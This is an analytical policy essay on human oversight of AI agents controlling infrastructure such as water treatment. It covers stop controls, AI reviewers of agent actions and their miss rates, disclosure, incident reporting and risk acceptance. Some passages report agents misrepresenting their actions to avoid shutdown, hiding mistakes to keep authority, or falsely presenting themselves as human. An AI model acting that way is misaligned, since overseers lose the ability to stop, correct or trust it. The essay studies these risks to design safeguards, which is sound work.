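Stopping the agent must also leave the plant in a safe state. Claude Code stops and asks the user after its automated reviewer blocks it three times in a row, or ends the session if no user is present. That is reasonable for coding, but ending a session halfway through a pump change at a water plant could drain the tanks. The stop control should therefore switch the plant to the utility's simple backup controller.

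The stop also cannot depend on the agent's cooperation. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Even a well-behaved agent may be too busy or too broken to process a stop command. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes a test for network operators that begins with a stop command that fails. The water utility could run this test by unplugging the link between the operator's screen and the gateway. If the gateway accepts the agent's commands only while it receives a regular signal from that screen, losing the link stops the agent automatically.

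### Keeping the ability to run the plant by hand

Once the agent has stopped, people have to run the plant. The best-known successful return to manual operation did not involve AI. On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and damaged devices that linked the control rooms to substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely and had to restore power manually.

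Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies restored power within about six hours, although US officials reported two months later that the companies were still operating under constraints. The recovery depended on manual controls, crews who knew how to use them, and enough crews to reach many sites at once. A company could lose any of these while its automation is working well. For example, the water utility's single night operator cannot watch the treatment plant and drive to a pumping station at the same time.

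People can lose skills quickly when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found such growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they began using the AI. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop, and nobody knows whether plant operators would lose skill at a similar rate.

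The utility has about six serious storms a year and five operators, so each operator handles roughly one storm a year even without an agent. If the agent takes over dosing in storms, they handle none. Each operator could set the dose by hand for one ordinary shift a month, which would take little extra staff time because the operator is already on duty. Storms are harder to practise because, if the agent doses better in a storm, switching it off for training puts the town at risk. The operators would need to practise with a simulator or records of past storms.

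A useful drill would begin without warning, with the agent off and the screens showing the confusing readings a real failure would produce. It would also time how long an operator takes to understand the plant's condition. If that takes 25 minutes, the fallback controller has to keep the plant safe for at least that long.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

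- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together these duties cover most of what an overseer needs. The safe-state requirement is particularly valuable because a stop button that leaves half-finished commands in a queue would probably not meet it.

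Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each action, and it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch or how quickly. A utility might therefore comply on paper by employing a trained operator who approves everything. The duty concerning automation bias also looks weak. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias, so an operator can be aware of it and still have it.

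Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act's approach to oversight does not suit systems meant to work largely without people. Their argument seems right for an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day, but less so for one that makes a few consequential requests each night. The duties do not apply yet and may never cover an agent that sets the everyday chlorine dose.

### Using AI to oversee AI

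Another AI system might be able to review an agent's actions if people cannot review 2,000 a day. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The data from real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which type of review to use and another AI model graded the harm.

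According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer runs a fast filter on each potentially risky command, then a slower step reasons about those the filter flags. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. In an early test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

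If those rates held at the water utility, the reviewer would catch 83 of the 100 harmful actions a year and wrongly block about eight harmless ones a day. The operator could check the blocked actions in 24 minutes a day, at three minutes each. About one in 36 of them would be harmful, instead of one in 456, which should make it easier to stay alert. But if the operator could release blocked actions and wrongly released 30% of the harmful ones, only 58 would stay blocked, hardly more than the 56 the operator stopped alone, though the checking would take far less time. Requiring a second person to agree before the most dangerous actions are released would keep more of the harmful ones blocked.

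These rates are for computer commands, and nobody knows whether they would hold for chlorine doses. Deleting a database looks dangerous in almost any context. But a chlorine setpoint of 1.2 mg/L is safe on an ordinary day and too low in a storm, and a reviewer that doesn't know about the storm would approve it.

A person and an AI reviewer may also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer allowed, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding a person therefore raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

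The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. AI reviewers may improve too, but a utility that relies on one has to test it against each new version of the agent. Anthropic, which makes both agents and AI reviewers, still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

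At the water utility, an AI reviewer would be most useful for the hundreds of routine actions that no operator has time to check. For the few that could leave too little chlorine in the town's water, the operator would still need time to think and a reading from a sensor that neither the agent nor the AI reviewer uses.

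## Disclosing that AI is involved

People can oversee an AI system only if they know it is there, and an operator may not know. Some control equipment now comes with AI built in, and CISA warns that this equipment may need an internet connection to work. A utility that replaces a worn-out pump controller could therefore acquire an AI system and a new route into its network without choosing either.

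Disclosing AI involvement means telling an operator, regulator, affected person or the public that a system uses AI, or that AI contributed to a decision or incident. Each audience makes different decisions, so a disclosure that helps one may be useless to another.

| Who tells whom | What they disclose | Decision it informs | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor to operator | Which functions use AI, how they fail, how to switch them off | Whether to buy, connect or disable the product | CISA's guidance (voluntary); EU AI Act for high-risk systems |
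| Operator to regulator | Where AI runs and what it can control | What to inspect or restrict | EU registration at national level; New York's inventory order |
| Operator to public | What AI may do without approval | Whether to object or take precautions | No general rule for utilities in the EU or US |
| Agent to the person or system it deals with | That it is an AI, and who answers for it | Whether to trust it or do what it asks | EU AI Act, for people only |
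| Anyone, after an incident | What the AI did | How to respond and prevent a repeat | Several, with different triggers |

### What vendors tell operators

CISA's December 2025 guidance advises operators to demand certain information before they buy, and to put it in the contract:

- which features of the product use AI, and what they do
- a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components much as a label lists ingredients, and where the AI models come from and run
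- how the vendor stores and uses the plant's data, including whether it trains models on them
- whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor
- when the operator can switch the AI features off

It also recommends that vendors tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Vendors commonly disclose flaws that attackers could exploit, but this would also cover mistakes that involve no attacker. Suppose a vendor learns that its dosing agent lowered the chlorine too far at another plant because a sensor had fouled. If the vendor tells the hypothetical water utility, the manager can withdraw the agent's permission that day. Without that warning, each plant has to discover the fault for itself.

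The guidance is voluntary, and a town with five operators has little power over a large supplier. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, to give buyers instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could be dangerous.

Operators can't rely on published information in place of a contract, because many developers publish little about safety testing. The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. It judged 13 of the agents to have the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

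The index counts only what developers make public, so some developers may have run tests and kept the results private. It also covers chat, browsing and office products rather than plant controllers. But if a vendor builds a control agent on one of those products, both the vendor and its customer lack the same public test results.

Even if each company discloses more, the utility might still lack the information it needs. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it. One company trains the model, another adds tools, a contractor connects the agent to the plant, and the manager later widens the agent's limits. All four could describe their own part accurately without anyone having tested the combination. Someone has to be responsible for that test, and a contract can specify who.

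### What operators tell regulators and the public

A regulator needs to know which plants use an AI system before it can act on a fault in that system. If a vendor reports that its agent mishandles floods, a regulator with an inventory can warn every affected plant within hours, without having to ask every utility in the country whether it uses the agent. New York's order that utilities list their AI uses should provide such an inventory.

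The AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in sensitive fields in a largely public EU database. Systems used in critical infrastructure are registered at national level instead. This gives national authorities a list of AI safety components in power and water plants without making it available to attackers. An AI agent that controls chemical dosing at a water plant would not appear on the list if it fell outside the high-risk class.

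These details come from the Act's 2024 text, which was amended in 2026. The high-risk rules for infrastructure have been postponed to December 2027, so operators have time to check the registration rule and the reporting deadline described below against the amended version.

US water utilities must give their customers a yearly report on water quality. The report does not have to mention AI, but the utility could use it to tell the public how AI is involved. A useful entry would be specific: "Software may raise the chlorine dose to 1.6 mg/L without approval. An operator must approve any reduction." A resident with a health condition could ask about the higher dose, and a local reporter could ask how often the software had used it. Whether residents should also have a say in the decision is a separate question about who may accept risk for them.

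California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, along with a report on each new model. It does not apply to utilities or to small vendors of control software. Residents could read all of these documents without learning whether an AI agent sets the chlorine dose in their water.

### How an agent identifies itself

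An agent that emails a supplier or bargains with another company's agent also has to identify itself. The AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This rule isn't limited to high-risk systems, but it does not cover an agent that contacts only other machines.

The software that sends an agent's messages should add the notice that AI is involved, so that disclosure doesn't depend on what the model writes. Asking the model to identify itself honestly is not enough. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine and at one point proposed delivering products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An infrastructure agent that made the same mistake could lead a supplier to believe that a technician was on the way.

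On the web, a program usually identifies itself to other machines with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. Anyone can copy that text, but a digital signature is harder to fake. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the public one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests this way. The Agent Index covers 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

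If a neighbouring town's agent asks the utility for extra water through a shared pipe, a valid signature shows that the request came from that agent and that nobody altered it on the way. The utility still can't tell from the signature whether the town needs the water or whether the agent may ask for it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed linking each running copy of an AI system to further information, such as its incident history. For infrastructure, the most useful additions would be the limits of the agent's authority and the phone number of someone on duty.

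### What operators and developers must report after an incident

Four sets of rules could apply when something goes wrong, but none was written for an ordinary mistake by an agent.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, or the operator if it cannot reach the provider | A high-risk system causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
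| EU NIS2 directive | Operators in sectors including energy and water | A significant incident affecting network and information systems | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| US CIRCIA | Infrastructure operators | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

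The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but operators do not have to report under it until a final rule from CISA takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. The proposed rule would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people.

Suppose the agent misjudges a storm and leaves the farthest street at 0.15 mg/L of chlorine overnight, below the 0.2 minimum, and nobody falls ill. In Europe, one night of low chlorine would probably not count as irreversible disruption. CIRCIA covers incidents in which someone jeopardises a computer system without lawful authority, but this agent had permission to set the dose. SB 53 covers far larger harms and applies to other companies. Drinking water rules might require the utility to report the low chlorine, but not that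 an agent chose the dose.

The most likely kind of agent failure could therefore go unrecorded in any AI or cyber reporting system, and no regulator would see the pattern even if it happened once at each of a hundred utilities.

### The SMART system and the November ground stop

In November 2026, many people suspected an AI system of causing a national emergency, though it almost certainly played no part. The system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is an advisory system rather than an agent, and is used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) describes how specialists at one office near Washington use it to combine about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. The specialists send recommendations to the FAA's command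 centre, which passes them on for controllers to consider.

The FAA started using SMART around Washington on 21 September. In a letter of 9 October from the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), some members of Congress objected that they had seen no safety evaluation of the software, which came from a 12-year, $875 million contract. Several sources had told them that frontline safety workers learned of the rollout only days ahead or not at all. On 13 October, House Democrats asked Congress's auditor to examine the software.

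On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. By the agency's count, SMART's advice had contributed to new routes for 180 flights since September. On average, each flight was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That saved 30 hours of flying in seven weeks, but it is not evidence about safety.

Three days later, at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, 17 of the 22 centres became unstable. Radar data and radio contact with aircraft grew unreliable while more than 3,500 planes were in the air. The FAA halted departures nationwide shortly before 4 p.m. and lifted the order at 8:15 p.m. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, calls it the longest such halt since the September 11 attacks. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the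 ground stop did not directly cause them all.

Suspicion fell on SMART because of the timing. *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that a journalist asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about the timing, and he replied, "We're looking at that." Air Space Intelligence, the company behind SMART, quickly denied any connection.

By evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was saying there was "no possible way" that SMART had played a part. He said this was because SMART does not connect to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

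The evidence gave less support to the officials' first account of what had failed. They blamed ageing equipment, and Duffy said that recently installed digital equipment had kept working. But the FAA's early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised the older equipment. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both sites. A recent change therefore appears to have triggered the failure, although the ageing equipment had made the network fragile.

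The companies then disagreed about the router. On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, compounded by a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, replied that its device had worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail", and that it does not make the router for which L3Harris has requested new software (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). On 1 December, the head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line (Associated Press, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). All three accounts concern the network, though they differ about who was at fault.

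### Which records could settle the question

Duffy's denial depended on what SMART connects to, so it was reasonable to make it before anyone knew which router was involved. But the public had to take his account of the connections on trust, and the denial left open the possibility that two systems with no direct link shared a network. America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), an online tracker that opened that afternoon, listed evidence that would have strengthened the case against SMART, including a shared network link that the rollout had changed. The table lists records that could answer such questions.

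| Record | Question it answers | What officials and companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Map of network connections | Could SMART's traffic reach the equipment that failed? | SMART does not connect to STARS or ERAM |
| Log of changes | What had changed shortly before 3:30 p.m.? | A new router, a circuit moved to fibre, SMART's expansion |
| Network traffic records | Where did the flood begin? | Two sites, in Texas and Arkansas |
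| Log of SMART's recommendations | Had anyone acted on its advice that afternoon? | People review its advice before controllers receive it |

The traffic records are the most convincing evidence because L3Harris in effect ran an experiment when it cut off two sites and the network stabilised. Timing was weak evidence because L3Harris had moved more than 70% of the network's planned connections from copper to fibre, so on almost any day some part of the system had recently changed. The timing fit the new router at least as well as it fit SMART, but few people outside the FAA knew about the router.

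None of this shows that SMART is safe. On 24 November, two weeks after the national rollout, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive proof that the FAA had validated it. According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), they also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. Test results and training records, rather than router logs, would address those concerns.

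The water utility would need similar records, and it would need to check them for the hour when the water left the plant. Suppose a technician finds low chlorine on the farthest street at 6 a.m. on Thursday. If the water took 30 hours to get there, it left the plant at midnight on Tuesday night. If the log shows that an operator was setting the dose by hand on Thursday morning, the manager might clear the agent by mistake. If the agent had also held water in the tanks and stretched the journey to 36 hours, the relevant dose would be the one at 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The manager needs the pumping record as well as the dosing record to work out which dose the water received.

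The log must also show who gave each command. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of users and other machines. If the agent uses the night operator's account, its commands look like the operator's, and either could be blamed for what the other did. Someone other than the vendor and the manager should keep a copy of the log, since both might have reasons to alter it.

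### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Some of the best evidence on disclosure comes from drinking water. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts water systems. When a federal rule made larger utilities mail water quality reports to their customers, those utilities cut their violations of drinking water rules by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. The study relies on recorded violations, so some utilities may have improved their testing or paperwork more than their water. Still, the results suggest that a utility can respond to disclosure even when its customers cannot switch to a competitor.

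Those reports told people about results they cared about, but telling people only that they are dealing with AI can have a different effect. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as skilled staff. When they disclosed at the start that they were bots, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers thought the disclosed bots knew less, even though they were the same bots.

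The label "AI" can change how people judge a service without giving them any information about its quality. That doesn't justify hiding the AI's involvement, because people are entitled to act on that information. But a notice to water customers should also include how often chlorine fell below the minimum before and after the utility deployed the agent.

Disclosure rules also fail when companies can decide that the rules don't apply to them. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. The AI Act has a similar weakness, because providers are the first to judge whether their systems are high-risk.

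### Objections to disclosure

Disclosure could help attackers. A public list of every plant that uses a certain agent would show a hacker where to try a newly discovered flaw, and a network map would be even more useful to them. Operators can limit this risk by giving the model version and the map only to the regulator, and telling residents what the agent is allowed to do and how well it has performed. Secrecy also protects less than operators might hope, because vendors like to advertise their customers. RL Core, for example, names the Drayton Valley plant and the chemical its agent controls there in its publicity.

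People can also stop noticing labels when they see too many. California has required warnings about carcinogens for decades, and they appear in so many places that many people no longer notice them. The same could happen to AI labels, particularly since CISA's widest definition of AI includes ordinary automatic control. A disclosure rule that used this definition would have required the utility to label its chlorine controller long before it bought an agent. A rule that covered only systems that can change the physical process without approval, or whose advice operators rely on for safety, would produce fewer notices and give people more reason to read them.

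The SMART case supports the complaint that people will blame AI by association, because the FAA's announcement of the rollout made the suspicion possible. But hiding the rollout would probably have made things worse. Employees and members of Congress already knew about it, and if the news had come out after the ground stop, Duffy's denial would have been much harder to believe. The FAA would have made his denial more credible if it had already published a validation report and a simple diagram of SMART's connections.

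The objection about liability is harder to answer. An operator who reports that an agent nearly under-dosed a town's water creates a document that a lawyer can use later, and a vendor that warns customers about a fault admits that its product has one. Both have reasons to say nothing, especially when nobody was hurt and nobody else noticed. CIRCIA partly addresses this by protecting the required reports from public records requests and limiting their use in lawsuits and enforcement. Those protections do not cover reports of an agent's mistake that isn't a cyber incident.

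### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation had the same problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

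The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. Analysts read it, call the reporter if they need more detail, and remove names and other identifying information. They add the anonymous version to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards. In return, the FAA waives penalties for a violation if the reporter filed within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

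A similar system for infrastructure agents would fill the gap left by the incident rules. If an agent requests approval to lower the chlorine setpoint during a storm and the night operator refuses, no law requires a report, but other utilities with the same agent would want to know. US states license water operators, so a state could, like the FAA, waive licence penalties for operators who report. The system would exclude accidents, so that people who drank unsafe water could still learn why and sue.

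The aviation model would need some changes. A report about an agent is useful only if it names the product, the model version and the permissions the agent had, but naming a product with only a few customers may identify the plant. A national body could delay publishing reports until it had several about the same product, and warn the vendor privately in the meantime. It would also need to protect the people who file reports from retaliation by their employers, because a manager with five operators can easily work out who was on duty. The FAA's promise covers only its own penalties, so it does not stop an airline from punishing a pilot.

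Voluntary reports also cannot show how often agents fail. If a utility files ten reports in a year and its neighbour files none, the first may have a worse agent or more candid staff. A regulator that wanted failure rates would have to require every utility to count events such as each time an operator overrides the agent or an interlock trips. The confidential reports could then help explain why those events happened.

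## Who may accept the remaining risk, and how much

Testing, permissions, oversight and disclosure can all make an agent safer, but some risk, called residual risk, remains after an operator has taken all the precautions it will take. Somebody can openly decide to accept that risk, or an organisation can end up running the agent without anyone having made the decision.

### A signature with an expiry date

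NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* requires a senior manager, called the authorizing official, to formally approve each information system before a US federal agency uses it. The official reviews the evidence, including known but unfixed faults, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody else can accept that risk, even by delegation. The official must consider harm to individuals, other organisations and the country, as well as to the agency.

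The approval sets conditions and usually an end date. If the agency monitors the system closely enough, the official can drop the end date, but must then review the risk and accept it again at set intervals.

Since April 2025 agencies have also had rules specifically for AI, issued by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. "High-impact" uses need extra safeguards, and IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* lists safety functions for critical infrastructure among them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, but the agency must publish the waiver and report it to the budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Chief AI officers have a conflict of interest because they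 are also responsible for promoting adoption. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates".

These rules do not bind a town's water utility, but the hypothetical utility could copy the form. Its manager might sign a page stating that the agent may raise the chlorine setpoint to 1.6 mg/L without approval, that the agent could fail to raise it in a storm, and that the manager accepts this risk until 1 December 2027. The page would also include a condition that the permission lapses if the vendor replaces the model.

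Without such a page, the utility can accept a risk by default. For example, a software update adds a feature, someone widens a limit to stop a nuisance alarm, and the night operators get used to approving requests quickly. If people later fall ill, the manager, the vendor and the town council can all truthfully say they never agreed to the arrangement that caused it. Pendleton and colleagues write that infrastructure sectors relying on AI are taking on new risks, "some of which are not yet well understood", which suggests this is already happening. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define in their policies who owns an agent's risk and who is legally accountable for it.

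A written acceptance of the remaining risk records who accepted it, when and why, so other people can challenge the decision before anything goes wrong. The signature alone doesn't make the decision a good one, because an official can sign without reading, just as an operator can approve an action without looking at it.

### Britain's limits

The best-known numerical guide to how much risk such a person may accept is *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It sorts risks into three regions according to one person's yearly chance of being killed.

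| Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | Region | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Tolerable | The operator must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and keep reviewing it |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | HSE does not usually ask for more |

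The upper limit allows more deaths than it seems to. In a town of 20,000 people, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 means two deaths a year, which the public would not tolerate from a water utility. At 1 in a million, the utility would cause one death every 50 years. HSE acknowledges that its upper limits "rarely bite", because risks that high usually cause public concern first and most industries keep risks well below the limits. In the late 1990s, for example, the yearly risk of death from using gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million.

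HSE has a separate limit for disasters at a single major industrial site. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warns that this figure may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam, so applying it to drinking water is questionable.

The limit also applies to one site at a time, so it doesn't account for common-mode failure. A thousand water plants could each meet the limit comfortably, but if they all ran the same agent, one flaw could cause outbreaks at all of them at once.

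### What "reasonably practicable" requires

Most risks fall in the middle region, where in practice the operator has to pay for a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE traces this test to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that an operator must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it.

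At the water utility, suppose a backup dosing pump would cut the yearly chance of an outbreak from 1 in 250 to 1 in 1,000, and an outbreak would cost the town $10 million. The expected yearly benefit is:

$10 million ÷ 250 − $10 million ÷ 1,000 = $30,000

If the pump costs $40,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because its benefit is only $30,000. Under the British test, the utility should probably still buy it, because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit. The utility could refuse a pump that cost $300,000 a year.

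This test can also favour using an agent. If an agent would greatly reduce risk during storms at a modest cost, a utility that refused to use it could be failing to do what is reasonably practicable. That argument is weak for now, because HSE expects operators to start from established good practice, and there is hardly any for agents in control roles. It would get stronger if other plants built up a good record with them.

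### Risks people choose and risks others impose

HSE's upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public, who have the risk imposed on them. Workers have some choice about their job and are paid for it.

The engineer Chauncey Starr made this distinction famous in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared the deaths caused by various activities with their benefits, assuming that society had settled by trial and error on levels of risk it found acceptable. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as the electricity supply.

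Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged this method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). The risks people live with may reflect ignorance, habit or a lack of alternatives, so they do not show what people find acceptable. The researchers asked members of a League of Women Voters branch in Oregon, and their spouses, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought many existing risks were too high. They wanted stricter standards for imposed risks, as well as for risks that were unfamiliar, poorly understood, hard to control or likely to kill many people at once.

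The survey was small and its participants were not typical of the country, so its numbers don't apply to a water plant today. Its list of features that bother people is still useful, because an agent that sets a town's chlorine dose has nearly all of them. A resident could reasonably want a stricter standard for the agent than for the old controller, even if both were equally likely to fail.

People also have different degrees of choice about a risk. A passenger in a driverless taxi has accepted a risk that a pedestrian crossing in front of it never chose. Residents can switch to bottled water for drinking, but only if they know they have a reason to.

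### A saving that pays the operator but not the public

Imagine a British power company that could save £2 million a year by letting an agent run part of its network. Each year, the agent has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a major blackout, which would cost the company £50 million in repairs, lost income and compensation. The blackout would cost society £2 billion in total, including the company's losses, because factories would stop, food would spoil and some people would be hurt.

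| | Company | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one blackout | £50 million | £2 billion |
| Expected cost per year (1/500 of that) | £0.1 million | £4 million |
| Saving per year | £2 million | £2 million |
| Expected result per year | £1.9 million gain | £2 million loss |
| Highest yearly chance of failure at which the agent pays | 1 in 25 | 1 in 1,000 |

The company would gain from a decision that leaves the country worse off. This can happen even when its managers are careful and honest, if they count only the costs in the company's own accounts.

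The last row matters because nobody would know the true chance of failure. By the rule of three, showing that it is no higher than 1 in 500 a year would take 1,500 years of operation without a failure. If the true figure were 1 in 2,000, the expected cost to society would be £1 million a year and the agent would be worth having. The public therefore has a strong interest in finding out whether the figure is 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000, while the company has almost none because it makes money either way.

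A law that made the company pay more would narrow the gap. For the company to turn the agent down at 1 in 500, a blackout would have to cost it more than £1 billion:

£2 million × 500 = £1 billion

A company worth £300 million could not pay that. It would go bankrupt, and the rest of the loss would stay with the people who suffered it.

### Three standards for "safe enough"

People who argue about whether an agent is safe enough often use different standards. Some require the agent to do the job no worse than a person. Others require the whole system to be safer with the agent than without it. Still others require the risk to be below a fixed limit, regardless of how safe the present system is.

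The same agent can pass one standard and fail another. These invented figures count the times in a decade when chlorine on the water utility's farthest street falls too low:

| Cause | Operators set the dose | Agent sets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing mistakes | 2 | 1 |
| Equipment faults that operators miss | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |

The agent is no worse than a person at dosing, since it makes half as many mistakes as the operators. But the system as a whole gets worse, because operators who no longer set the dose know the plant less well and miss more faults. If the regulator had a fixed limit of one low reading per decade, the utility would exceed it with or without the agent, and the regulator could hardly close the town's only water plant.

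"No worse than people" is the weakest of the three standards when used alone, because it leaves out how the agent affects everyone else's work and the chance that many copies fail together. It also depends on which people the agent is compared with, since a rested, experienced operator is a much harder standard to meet than a tired one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the harder standard for driverless cars, which must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also aims to make roads safer overall than they would otherwise be, which is the second standard.

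Comparing the agent with the present system has a different weakness, because it sets a low standard for a bad utility. If a neighbouring town has 20 low readings a decade, an agent that causes 19 would be acceptable there. The comparison can also hide who bears the risk, since an agent could halve the town's total number of low readings while moving all of them to one street. A fixed limit on each person's risk prevents that. HSE calls this an equity-based criterion, and notes that critics think it leads regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases.

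I think an operator should have to meet both of the stronger standards by making the whole system safer and keeping each person's risk within a fixed limit. Where a plant already exceeds the limit, as in the table, a regulator could allow an agent that clearly reduces the risk while the utility does the other work needed to meet the limit.

### Who pays after a failure

An agent cannot pay compensation, lose a licence or go to prison. DeBardeleben calls this "accountability asymmetry". A human operator choosing a dose knows that a reckless choice could end their career, and that knowledge affects the choice. Nothing comparable restrains an agent, because the consequences fall on the people and companies around it. Engineers can correct an agent afterwards by retraining it, but this does not deter it beforehand. DeBardeleben also doubts that giving agents something to lose would help, since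 an agent that wanted to keep its authority might hide its mistakes.

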